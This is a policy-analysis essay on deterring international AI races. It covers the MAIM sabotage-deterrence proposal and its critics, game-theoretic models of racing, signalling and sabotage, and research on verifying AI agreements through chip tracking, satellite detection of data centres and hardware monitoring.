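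Explanations may not help much. Mueller notes that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences believe actions over words and look for actions that fit their existing suspicions. A government that thinks it faces containment also expects the pressure to continue after it complies, which brings back the assurance problem. It will probably try to become less dependent on foreign chips and less open to foreign inspection.

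### The critique by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr

In March 2025, soon after the MAIM paper appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr published a critique called *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. They doubted that even a credible threat would deter. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their argument that a state halting its AI development faces "essentially the same costs" as one that suffers a MAIM attack, because either way it loses the programme. A state that continues might at least escape attack and succeed.

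This argument is strongest when the threat covers a country's whole effort to build advanced AI. It is weaker when the threat covers only an intelligence recursion, because a state could give that up and keep its data centres, researchers and most of the economic benefits of AI, all of which it might lose in an attack. The state therefore has much less to lose by complying with this narrow demand than by defying it, provided it believes the demand will stay narrow.

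The three RAND researchers also argued that a state could escape the threat by developing AI quickly. In Mazarr's later restatement, a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could then block an attack, and so defeat their strategy. The threat would therefore fail against the fastest developer, which is the state its rivals would most want to stop.

For this to happen, the state would need an enormous lead over its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that no single step in capability may be enough. A state whose AI had reached level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. They add that a very rapid advance makes loss of control more likely, and a state that lost control of its AI could not use its lead. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear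 power, since the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. But a leader who believed in the veto might sprint for it anyway.

The critics worried most that states would watch each other with something close to paranoia, since nobody would know exactly when a rival's AI had become dangerous. The result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers has similarly warned that a state could mistake normal activity for a threat and carry out needless sabotage. A false alarm could be worse if leaders already thought conflict was coming. In an article on misperception and war, Jervis warned that statesmen who see war as inevitable may conclude that striking first is the only way to limit the destruction.

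Sarah Kreps gives a reason to think slowing AI down might make this worse. She argues in her chapter of the same collection that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how capable a rival's AI is, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. If she is right, successful deterrence would prolong the period of greatest suspicion. Miles Brundage argues in the next chapter that speed is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the extra time comes with much better information about what rivals are doing. Threats of sabotage could provide that time, but they also give governments reasons to hide what they are doing.

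### How much of the danger comes from racing itself

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They also reject the critics' description of sabotage threats as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that it fits the bid for dominance and that the threat is self-defence.

MAIM is rightly compared with an unregulated race, but the comparison answers some concerns about an arms race better than others. A racing state would protect its models from theft and try to finish quickly even if nobody threatened it. Without such threats, however, it would have less reason to disperse its facilities, and its rival would have less reason to build the means to attack them. The appeal to self-defence also settles little, because each side in a spiral sincerely believes it is defending itself.

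Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who later wrote with Rendall about the triple risk of racing, argue more sympathetically for deterrence. They oppose racing but don't count MAIM as a form of it, because mutual deterrence slows both sides. A state that expects others to disable its most advanced project has less reason to rush, and so does its rival. The delay would give researchers more time to make AI controllable and governments more time for slow work such as passing laws and negotiating. It would also make each year of cooperation more valuable, although they admit that enough hostility could destroy most cooperation.

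They expect the delay to be temporary because researchers would keep finding more efficient ways to train AI and chips would keep improving, neither of which depends on one huge data centre. Eventually a state could pass the current frontier with smaller or more scattered facilities that rivals would struggle to disable.

Their main warning is that the only remaining threat could be a missile strike, which they call "dangerously unstable". AI systems might find and fix security flaws so quickly that even the best-funded cyberattacks failed, while better surveillance made covert sabotage too difficult. They imagine a state that has begun hiding its most advanced work. Its rival wrongly concludes that the work is in a particular data centre, fires on it to uphold deterrence, and risks nuclear war. This could happen even if cyberattacks and covert sabotage still worked elsewhere, because one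 frightened state might be unable to use them, or they might do too little damage to a project it considered urgent.

MAIM's gradual escalation depends on those gentler options, so protection that removes them could make a threatened state less safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM also works only if the important governments already believe in it. A state that had not understood the threat, or did not think superintelligence dangerous, could cross a line without meaning to challenge anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not say whether deterrence or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation, and they left open whether states should pursue deterrence at all.

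### Should AI facilities stay exposed?

MAIM works only if AI projects remain open to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think they will for some time, because protecting them would slow a racing state, and the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily. If a state hardened its projects and also refused to negotiate, they would take that as ample confirmation of "belligerent intentions".

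The critics would have states do exactly what Hendrycks and Khoja find so alarming. Mueller recommends minimising vulnerabilities that might invite a preventive attack, and protection is central to the resilience strategies of Mazarr and of Frelinger and Mueller. In Mazarr's account, MAIM turns Cold War logic upside down. Nuclear peace rested on each side's knowledge that a first strike would fail to prevent retaliation, whereas MAIM makes the first strike a permanent institution. (Mueller and Mazarr wrote or co-wrote most of this criticism, so its consistency is not several independent judgements.)

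Both camps borrow from nuclear strategy. In the Cold War, stability required each side's weapons to be safe from attack and its cities to be exposed. The critics treat an AI project like a missile submarine, whose ability to survive an attack reassures everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja treat it more like a missile defence, which could let its owner attack without fear of retaliation. The superpowers limited such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Which comparison fits depends on what the project is for, and the same building might house projects of both kinds. Protecting the AI that runs a country's hospitals and power stations threatens nobody, but protecting a secret intelligence recursion could be very threatening.

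Mueller recognises that a state can't maximise both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure. But he thinks most protective measures give a state little power to attack, so they should not frighten a rival much. In Jervis's terms, that is true when the rival fears attack, but less so when it fears the AI itself and is counting on being able to disable it. Mueller also doubts that deliberate vulnerability is practical. The American AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies, so the government could not easily expose enough of it to reassure China. Exposure also reassures a rival only if the rival thinks it could do enough damage to stop the exposed state from misbehaving.

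If the United States followed the critics' advice while China followed Hendrycks and Khoja's, China would see defensive American measures as proof of a bid for dominance. The spiral model describes this pattern, which suggests that hardening alone is poor evidence of intent. Some precautions avoid this problem. For example, a state that gets better at tracing attacks can discourage them without hiding its own projects or threatening anyone else's.

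### What would tell restraint from provocation

In a passage that the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki quotes, Jervis advised people arguing about threats to ask what adversary behaviour would count for or against their view. For sabotage deterrence, the most useful thing to watch would be the work that the threat names. The threat has probably restrained a rival that stops letting AI systems design their successors but continues its ordinary AI research in plain view, and has probably provoked one that speeds up the named work or moves it somewhere harder to see.

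Some protective measures are better evidence of a state's intentions than others. Better passwords and background checks guard against criminals and spies, so a company might adopt them even without a threat of sabotage. Undeclared duplicate sites do much less against ordinary thieves, and they are expensive and slow down a state that is racing. A government that started building them soon after a threat would show that it took the threat seriously and did not intend to comply.

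Timing matters because of Hendrycks and Khoja's point about racing. If spending on AI and cyber forces was already rising steeply, a further rise after the threat would prove little. An observer would want to know whether the trend had changed, and whether spending had risen similarly in countries that had received no threat.

The threatening state could also test its rival by easing the pressure slightly, for example by promising not to sabotage one declared data centre in return for a visit. The spiral model predicts that a frightened rival would respond with some openness of its own, while the deterrence model predicts that an ambitious one would take the concession and use the protected site for forbidden work. The offer should be small and easy to withdraw, since the state does not yet know which kind of rival it faces.

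A sudden drop in visible activity would be the hardest response to interpret. The threat gives a rival reason to stop its project or to hide it, and the two would look the same in satellite images.

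## What game-theoretic models show

A threatened state may stop its AI project or only hide it, depending on what it expects to gain, what it fears, and what it thinks its rival will do. Game theorists make this reasoning exact by specifying the players, their choices, and how much each player values every outcome. In models of AI competition these values are mostly assumptions, so the results are useful mainly for showing what one would have to believe to expect threats or agreements to work, not for predicting what governments will do.

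Most of the models build on one of two games, both of which appeared in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's made-up payoffs. In each, both states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. In a coordination game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, it does better by racing only if its rival races. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda, gives typical stag hunt payoffs of 3 each if both players cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, outcomes in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. A treaty to end a prisoner's dilemma has to leave states worse off if they cheat, while in a coordination game it may be enough to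 convince each state that the other will comply.

### When racing stops being the dominant choice

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out what separates the two games. Their model, written for RAND, has two identical countries. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk, and one of them is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). The winner receives A, and the other country receives a smaller benefit, B, from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, their chances of winning are equal. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both also bear a cost c, for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war. The expected payoffs for the country choosing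 the row are:

| | Rival keeps baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep baseline pace | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival keeps to the baseline pace, accelerating pays only when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the increase in a country's chance of winning, multiplied by how much better it is to win than to lose. If a cautious country would still win one race in four against an accelerating rival, accelerating against a cautious rival raises its chance of winning by 0.25. Accelerating then remains the dominant choice until the loss from the shared danger exceeds a quarter of the winner's advantage, when the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game.

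Mutual racing remains an equilibrium however large the danger is. If a country expects its rival to accelerate, both of its payoffs (the right-hand column) include −c, so the danger doesn't affect its choice and it should accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a shared fear of catastrophe would not be enough for the United States and China to cooperate, and that each would also need a way to check what the other was doing.

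In a second version, the countries repeatedly choose a pace until AGI arrives, and both earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. A country can hold back for as long as its rival does, and accelerate permanently if the rival ever accelerates. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, this arrangement is stable as long as mutual restraint earns more per round than mutual racing. That condition may not hold, because companies that build better AI sooner often earn more from it. The arrangement also weakens as AGI becomes more likely to arrive in the next round, since a cheat may then win before its rival can punish it. The punishment also leaves both countries racing and exposes the punisher to the same danger as the cheat. The model doesn't include sabotage, which could slow the cheat down instead, at some risk of war.

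Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use a different argument to reach the coordination game. They accept the usual assumptions behind racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that rational states know it. But they argue that these assumptions also give rivals reason to attack the project and make losing control of the system disastrous. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. A government that expects superintelligence to be so powerful should therefore fear a race to build it. Katzke and Futerman represent this with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. On the reading that fits their argument, a lone racer gets 2 and a state that holds back alone gets 0.

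With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. With the typical stag hunt payoffs, the chance would have to be at least one in two. Katzke and Futerman infer that imperfect verification could be good enough, because the worse a state expects the race to be, the less certain it needs to be that its rival will hold back. They also doubt that a treaty would need military enforcement, because leaders who understood how easily a race could lead to war might need no further warning. So the possibility of attack still helps to restrain states, although no government has to announce a threat.

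Their conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 10, and a government that thought the dangers exaggerated would use a smaller one. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which racing makes sense. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, it will race. Verification that lowered the 20 per cent to below 10 would reverse the decision, but a more suspicious government would need better verification.

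### Leaders and laggards

These models treat the two states as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one of them a head start. Each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent risk that it loses control, which is a catastrophe for both states. If a pausing state wins, there is no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, which is nothing if the winner takes all. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states, so if C is 3, it is three times as bad as a safe win is good. The paper calls the pause a moratorium, but a pausing state can still win in the model, so the choice is closer to slow and careful development than to a complete stop.

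The formulas give the lowest C at which each state would pause. The figures below assume that the winner takes all and that there is little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. In the lower two rows, the frontrunner has a head start that would give it an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states followed the same policy.

| | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
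|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | C of at least 1.6 | C of at least 8.9 |
| Frontrunner | any C | C of at least 1.4 |
| Laggard | C of at least 3.6 | C of at least 16.4 |

Equal states both race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a coordination game, where each will pause if it trusts the other to. Above 8.9, each will pause regardless of what the other does.

When there is a clear leader, the difficulty is restraining the laggard rather than establishing mutual trust. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". The frontrunner can be careful because it will probably win anyway, whereas the laggard's best hope is to take risks. Discussions of MAIM tend to focus on laggards threatening the leader. Here, a leader that could credibly threaten the laggard's project might be able to restrain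 it, though sabotage is not an option in this model either.

The thresholds fall when winning matters less. If the winner's advantage is 30 per cent smaller, the figures for equal states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. If technological uncertainty doubles instead, they drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that cuts corners can be less confident of winning.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These are evidence of growing concern, but they do not show whether any government thinks a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supports building it and scientists broadly agree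 that it can be done safely.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

One might expect a large enough disaster to frighten everyone into waiting. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it will not if both states would suffer equally whoever caused it. In Tan's model, two states are already racing, and the first to deploy AGI ends the game. If the system is safe, the leader gets most of its value and the follower gets the rest. If it is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe. Let π be the probability that the system is safe, V its value, S the follower's share, D the cost of the catastrophe and I the leader's investment. Then:

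leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

A state deploys when its payoff from leading is higher than its payoff from following. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the state deploys once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π). A larger D does not change that threshold, but it raises the value that AGI would need for deployment to be worthwhile in itself. The range of conditions in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it, which Tan calls the "suicide region", therefore widens as D grows.

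Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that waits can expect to survive. If neither side strikes first, neither suffers retaliation, so a more destructive second strike makes striking first less attractive without making waiting any worse. In Tan's race, a state that waits leaves the decision to its rival and bears the same risk of catastrophe.

Tan contrasts this result with that of Abraham and colleagues, but in their model, too, the shared harm stops affecting a country's choice once it expects its rival to accelerate. The models differ in that Abraham and colleagues' countries can avoid the harm by both holding back, whereas Tan's have no option in which nobody deploys. If waiting made a country's rival even somewhat more likely to wait, the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

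Tan adds that a state that thinks itself more careful than its rival has another incentive to deploy first, equal to D times the difference it sees between the two states' chances of building a safe system. This incentive grows with D, so the governments most afraid of AI could race hardest.

Tan's remedies change the parts of the payoffs that do not cancel. One is a penalty that falls only on the deploying state, such as forfeiting a deposit. A credible threat of sabotage could have a similar effect, since it also falls on only one side. Another is to share the prize. Giving the follower a quarter of the value doubles the threshold for deployment, and an equal split removes the incentive to be first. Tan expects verification to calm states while both are far from AGI, but warns that it could set off a sprint near the end, when a lagging state learns that its rival is about to win. Tan therefore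 recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the gains.

### Sabotage as a choice

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, includes sabotage among the choices open to the United States and China. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both to adopt a policy of sabotage. Root then adds the "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play and possible preemptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing the wrong goals) and proliferation.

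This mutual sabotage differs from the standoff that MAIM's proposers hope for, in which governments seldom have to carry out their threats. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, neither side can make its sabotage depend on what the other does. Sabotage is then just a way of competing, and good behaviour gives a country no protection from it. Repeated play allows conditional threats. It made restraint possible in Abraham and colleagues' model, but Root finds that it increases the incentive to compete.

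An invented example shows how much depends on whether good behaviour is a protection. Suppose that a state gains 10 if it races alone and succeeds, and 4 if it pauses. If its rival sabotages it, it ends up with −2 in either case. The rival sabotages a racing state with probability s, and a pausing state by mistake with probability f. On average, racing is worth 10(1 − s) − 2s, or 10 − 12s, and pausing is worth 4(1 − f) − 2f, or 4 − 6f. Pausing pays if

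4 − 6f ≥ 10 − 12s

which simplifies to s ≥ 0.5 + 0.5f.

| How often the rival sabotages a pausing state | How often it must sabotage a racing state to deter it |
|---|---|
| Never (f = 0) | At least 50 per cent of the time |
| 30 per cent of the time (f = 0.3) | At least 65 per cent of the time |
| As often as a racing state (f = s) | Every time |

In the last case, sabotage deters only if it is certain, and even then it barely works. The state gets −2 whatever it does, so it has no positive reason to pause.

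A threatening state could therefore deter less by becoming more aggressive. If it catches 60 per cent of racing states and wrongly sabotages 10 per cent of pausing ones, racing is worth 2.8 and pausing 3.4, so the threat works. If it acts on weaker evidence, it might catch 70 per cent of racing states but wrongly sabotage half of the pausing ones. Racing would then be worth 1.6 and pausing 1, so the threat would fail. Better intelligence or a more believable promise to spare states that comply could restore deterrence without any new means of attack.

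Rewards can partly replace threats, but only if sabotage depends on whether a state races or pauses. Suppose a treaty raises the value of pausing from 4 to 6. If the rival makes no mistakes, it then needs to sabotage racing states only a third of the time to deter them, rather than half. If f is 0.3, the required rate falls from 65 to about 53 per cent. But if the rival sabotages racing and pausing states equally often, the reward makes no difference, because a state is as likely to lose the reward if it pauses as it is to lose the gains from racing if it races.

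The numbers are arbitrary, but the result for f = s holds whenever a successful race is worth more than an undisturbed pause and sabotage leaves the state equally badly off whether it races or pauses. It is less clear that s could be high at all, since sabotage may do too little damage, as *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues. If so, even perfect accuracy would not make the threat work, and the threatening state would have to rely more on making a pause worthwhile.

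### What a leader's promise has to cost

In the example, the threatening state has to promise to spare a state that complies. Patell and Guest, with the United States in mind, instead model the leading developer's promise not to abuse its lead. In their model, the leader will soon have a decisive strategic advantage, and a rival can start a preventive war before then. The leader is either restrained and would gain nothing by dominating the rival, or aggressive and would gain a great deal. The leader knows which type it is, but the rival knows only the probabilities.

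The game has three steps:

1. The leader chooses a signal of restraint, which may cost it something.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a war. A war is costly for both and ends the game.
3. If there is no war, the leader gets its advantage and either exploits it or leaves the rival alone.

Apart from the cost of the signal, both states score zero if the leader leaves the rival alone. The rival would rather have peace than war, but would rather have war than domination. The outcome then depends on when the leader has to pay for its signal. Patell and Guest compare four possibilities:

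| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Can it reassure the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that it would be embarrassing to break | Yes, if the cost is at least the gain from dominance |
| Reducible cost | In advance, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets that a third party holds | Yes, on the same condition |
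| Sunk cost | In advance, whatever it does later | Building a military base abroad | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base | No |

Sunk costs, which the leader bears whatever it does, can't show that it is restrained, because they leave dominance as tempting as before. An aggressive leader would willingly bear them to avoid a war, since peace gives it the chance to dominate its rival later. A restrained leader gains less from peace, so any cost high enough to discourage an aggressive leader would discourage a restrained one too. In an ordinary crisis, by contrast, costly preparations can show that a state cares enough to fight.

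A signal can work if the leader would face a penalty for breaking its word that is at least as large as an aggressive leader's gain from dominance. Both kinds of leader then send the signal, which game theorists call a pooling equilibrium. The rival still can't tell which kind it faces, but it doesn't need to, because even an aggressive leader would gain nothing by breaking its word.

A signal that only a restrained leader would send is much harder to find. Patell and Guest show that one can exist if an aggressive leader would rather fight a war than leave its advantage unused. The loss from breaking the promise would then have to be at least as large as the gain from dominance plus the losses from the war.

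In this model, a threat and a promise support each other. The leader binds itself because the rival would otherwise attack, which gives the rival reason to refrain. But this works only if the rival drops its threat once it sees the leader's signal.

In practice, the penalty for breaking a pledge might have to be enormous. A public pledge puts a government's reputation at stake, but American voters may not mind their government breaking its word to an adversary if they benefit. Other countries might be too weak by then to punish it. Patell and Guest think the loss of reputation would still be some deterrent, because ruling as a tyrant is less attractive than prospering as an admired country, but they doubt that it would be enough.

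They see more promise in escrow, in which a third party holds assets and returns them only if the owner keeps an agreement. But the leader could comply until it got its assets back and then attack. A deposit large enough to hurt today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. And a dominant leader might be able to take its deposit back by force.

Patell and Guest's main answer to the first problem is to leave the assets in escrow indefinitely. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. For the second problem, the deposit could grow with the economy or consist of things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as historical artefacts. For the third, the custodian could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack,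 so the leader would have to strike its victim and the custodian at the same time.

A more drastic idea is to make punishment automatic. For instance, sensors that detected an American first strike might cut the power to important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent, since UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious violation unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But an adversary might fake the evidence that triggers the punishment, and the more the leader stood to lose, the surer it would want to be that this was impossible.

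The leader could also try to make domination impossible instead of attaching penalties to it. It might build weapons that work only in response to an attack, or AI systems that refuse to help subdue another country. This would reassure the rival completely if the rival could confirm it. But the rival would have to rule out secret weapons and AI systems that lack these restrictions, which is much harder than examining the declared ones. Patell and Guest regard escrow, automatic punishment and restricted weapons as speculative, and think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to them today.

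Even a well-designed promise may fail if the leader's aims change. Patell and Guest add a probability that a restrained leader turns aggressive before it gets its advantage. If the cost of breaking the promise is too small to restrain its new aims, the rival will hold back only when

probability of turning aggressive ≤ cost of war / cost of being dominated

where both costs are the rival's own. If war would be a fifth as bad for the rival as domination, it will tolerate at most a 20 per cent chance of betrayal.

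Patell and Guest apply this ratio to war, but it also applies to sabotage. Carrying out covert sabotage would usually harm the rival far less than fighting a war, so the rival could act on a much smaller suspicion. If sabotage were certain to work and harmed the rival only a fiftieth as much as domination would, any chance of betrayal above 2 per cent would justify it. The chance would have to be higher if sabotage might fail or would only delay the leader. Reliable sabotage that does the rival little harm thus reduces the need for war, but it also makes it harder for any promise to protect the leader's projects.

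The same reasoning supports Patell and Guest's view that an uncertain rival is easier to reassure. The rival may doubt that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, or that it would use one to dominate. Either doubt lowers the rival's estimate of the probability of domination, which helps bring it under the limit.

For such cases, Patell and Guest suggest combining several smaller measures. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI systems should behave. It could also require the president to consult Congress before using force against another state, and give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes. These measures would somewhat increase the penalty for breaking a promise or give the rival some evidence of American intentions. They could also backfire. New rules for weapons designed with AI's help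 might convince a rival that such weapons were coming and lead it to speed up its own work.

### Which assumptions divide the models

The models disagree about whether a state reduces the risk of catastrophe by holding back while its rival races. According to Abraham and colleagues, and to Tan, it does not. In Roussel and colleagues' model, holding back helps because the careful state may still win and build a safe system, so a state that is frightened enough will pause alone. In practice, the answer depends on whether a careful developer could finish ahead of a reckless one.

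The models also differ on whether mutual restraint is still possible. In Katzke and Futerman's model, the states have not yet committed to a course, while in Tan's they are already racing and each assumes the other is accelerating. Both models could accurately describe the same two countries at different times. If so, a treaty would be much easier to reach before either government concluded that the other was racing, and a threat that convinced a rival that the race had begun could make agreement harder.

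Models differ on whether a bigger prize encourages racing. In the models of Abraham and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues, and Tan, a greater advantage for the winner makes racing more attractive. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage also makes the race more dangerous, partly because rivals would attack to prevent it. Their coordination game therefore already includes something like sabotage deterrence. If rivals could not or would not attack, a lone racer would be more likely to benefit from winning, and the game might turn back into a prisoner's dilemma.

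Finally, the models make different assumptions about what states know about each other. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information about benefits and risks. In Patell and Guest's game, the rival can't see the leader's intentions, and mistaken sabotage is possible only because a state can misjudge what its rival is doing. Tan expects uncertainty about a rival's progress to make states hurry. Roussel and colleagues conjecture the opposite, that a pause would be easier to sustain if states were less sure how far ahead or behind they were. If they are right, inspectors would do better to confirm that each side is keeping to the limits without revealing how far ahead or behind it is.

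## What studies of monitoring and verification show

Sabotage threats and treaties both work only if governments detect violations in time. Without an agreement, each government depends on satellites, spies and public records. A treaty can add inspectors, sensors and each country's declarations about its own chips.

### Why progress is hard to see

In a guest commentary for AI Frontiers in August 2025, Arnold gave four reasons to doubt that the United States and China could watch each other well enough for MAIM to work.

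Chips and data centres are the most visible signs of AI progress, but counting them is a poor way for governments to measure it, because AI also improves through better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than the leading American ones, and senior officials from two American administrations said it had surprised them. Counting chips can also cause false alarms. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service, American officials might conclude that it was racing ahead and sabotage a harmless project.

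Progress may also be too fast to monitor reliably. If a breakthrough led to superintelligence within days, a rival would have to either wait for better information or attack based on what it already knew. Arnold fears that each side would expect the other to attack early, and so would want to attack first.

The work is also scattered across many companies and sites, including at least a dozen American laboratories. Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because American laboratories are poorly protected while Chinese ones have close ties to a government with few limits on surveillance at home. But Chinese companies publish many of their models, so outsiders can learn something about their progress.

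Spying can also cause a crisis. A spy who can watch a rival's research can often steal it too, so a government that catches one may assume the spy was stealing. Arnold expects governments to respond with more secrecy, and perhaps with false information about their progress.

AI research is harder to detect when it needs fewer chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. But several of the most important innovations work differently at large scale, so researchers have to test them on many more chips. Spies could therefore miss a discovery and still notice a country putting it to use.

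### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and asked which measures would fail first as dangerous AI came to need fewer chips. They expect monitoring of known chips and tracking of new ones to remain workable, but finding hidden chips is the weak point. Open methods, mainly satellite images, can find most data centres with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100 chips, because a centre that size uses about ten megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. The smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building.

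The figure of 10,000 comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also applies only if nobody is trying to hide. If a state is hiding sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out ones with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the largest would be difficult to conceal.

How much a hidden site of 10,000 H100s matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Four of the eight proposals cap the computation used to train a model, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At a realistic rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each H100, the site would pass the lowest cap in about three days and the highest in about eight years. A lower cap keeps countries further from danger, but a cheat could break it sooner.

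Ownership records help to estimate the most AI chips a country could be hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is, and Epoch AI had identified the data centres that house only 15 per cent of the chips.

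*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than hoping to detect secret data centres. This is feasible because few companies are involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the specialised memory, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Most of these companies are in the United States or countries friendly to it, so the United States could do some of this tracking without China's consent. China would find it much harder to track American chips without a treaty.

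### Checking declared data centres

The broadest study of what a treaty could verify is *Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025 by Harack, Trager and colleagues, a group led by Oxford researchers. It assesses several kinds of agreement under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. The researchers think countries could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared AI project. Most proposed AI treaties need rules about what data centres compute, which they think cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They expect rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain only partly verifiable.

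Harack and colleagues also conclude that satellites and spies cannot verify such rules without the other country's cooperation. They can reveal how much a rival is building, but they cannot reliably show what its computers are doing. This is a serious difficulty for MAIM because its main proposed red line, an intelligence recursion, is something computers do.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), describes six sources of evidence about compliance. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle, each could verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. For now, only the methods that rely on people are close to ready,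 and nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

Taken together, these studies suggest the following picture:

| What countries might check | What they could use now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Declared chips stay where they are | Inspectors could count chips and install cameras as soon as they had access | Armed forces may refuse to reveal where their chips are |
| New chips go to declared sites | Records from a small number of manufacturers | Chips already sold, and theft in transit |
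| Nobody has a large hidden data centre | Satellites, ownership records and informants | Smaller or deliberately concealed sites |
| A large training run is what its owner declares | Security features on some existing chips | Nobody has yet shown that a complete system can withstand a determined cheat |
| Nobody is doing forbidden research | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Many experiments need very few chips |

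Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. New features inside the chips would take several years to spread. A suspicious government also could not fully examine a finished chip without destroying it. Full verification would need at least a year of serious preparation, and perhaps a few years. Governments that wait for a crisis before they start would probably have to rely on people for verification.

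Recent work suggests that most of the engineering has yet to be done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no prototype of a system for several parties to jointly authorise a training run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record a cluster's data traffic for later checks. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) uses measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip. This is design and laboratory work, whereas a treaty would need equipment that works in thousands of data centres even when a hostile state tries to fool it.

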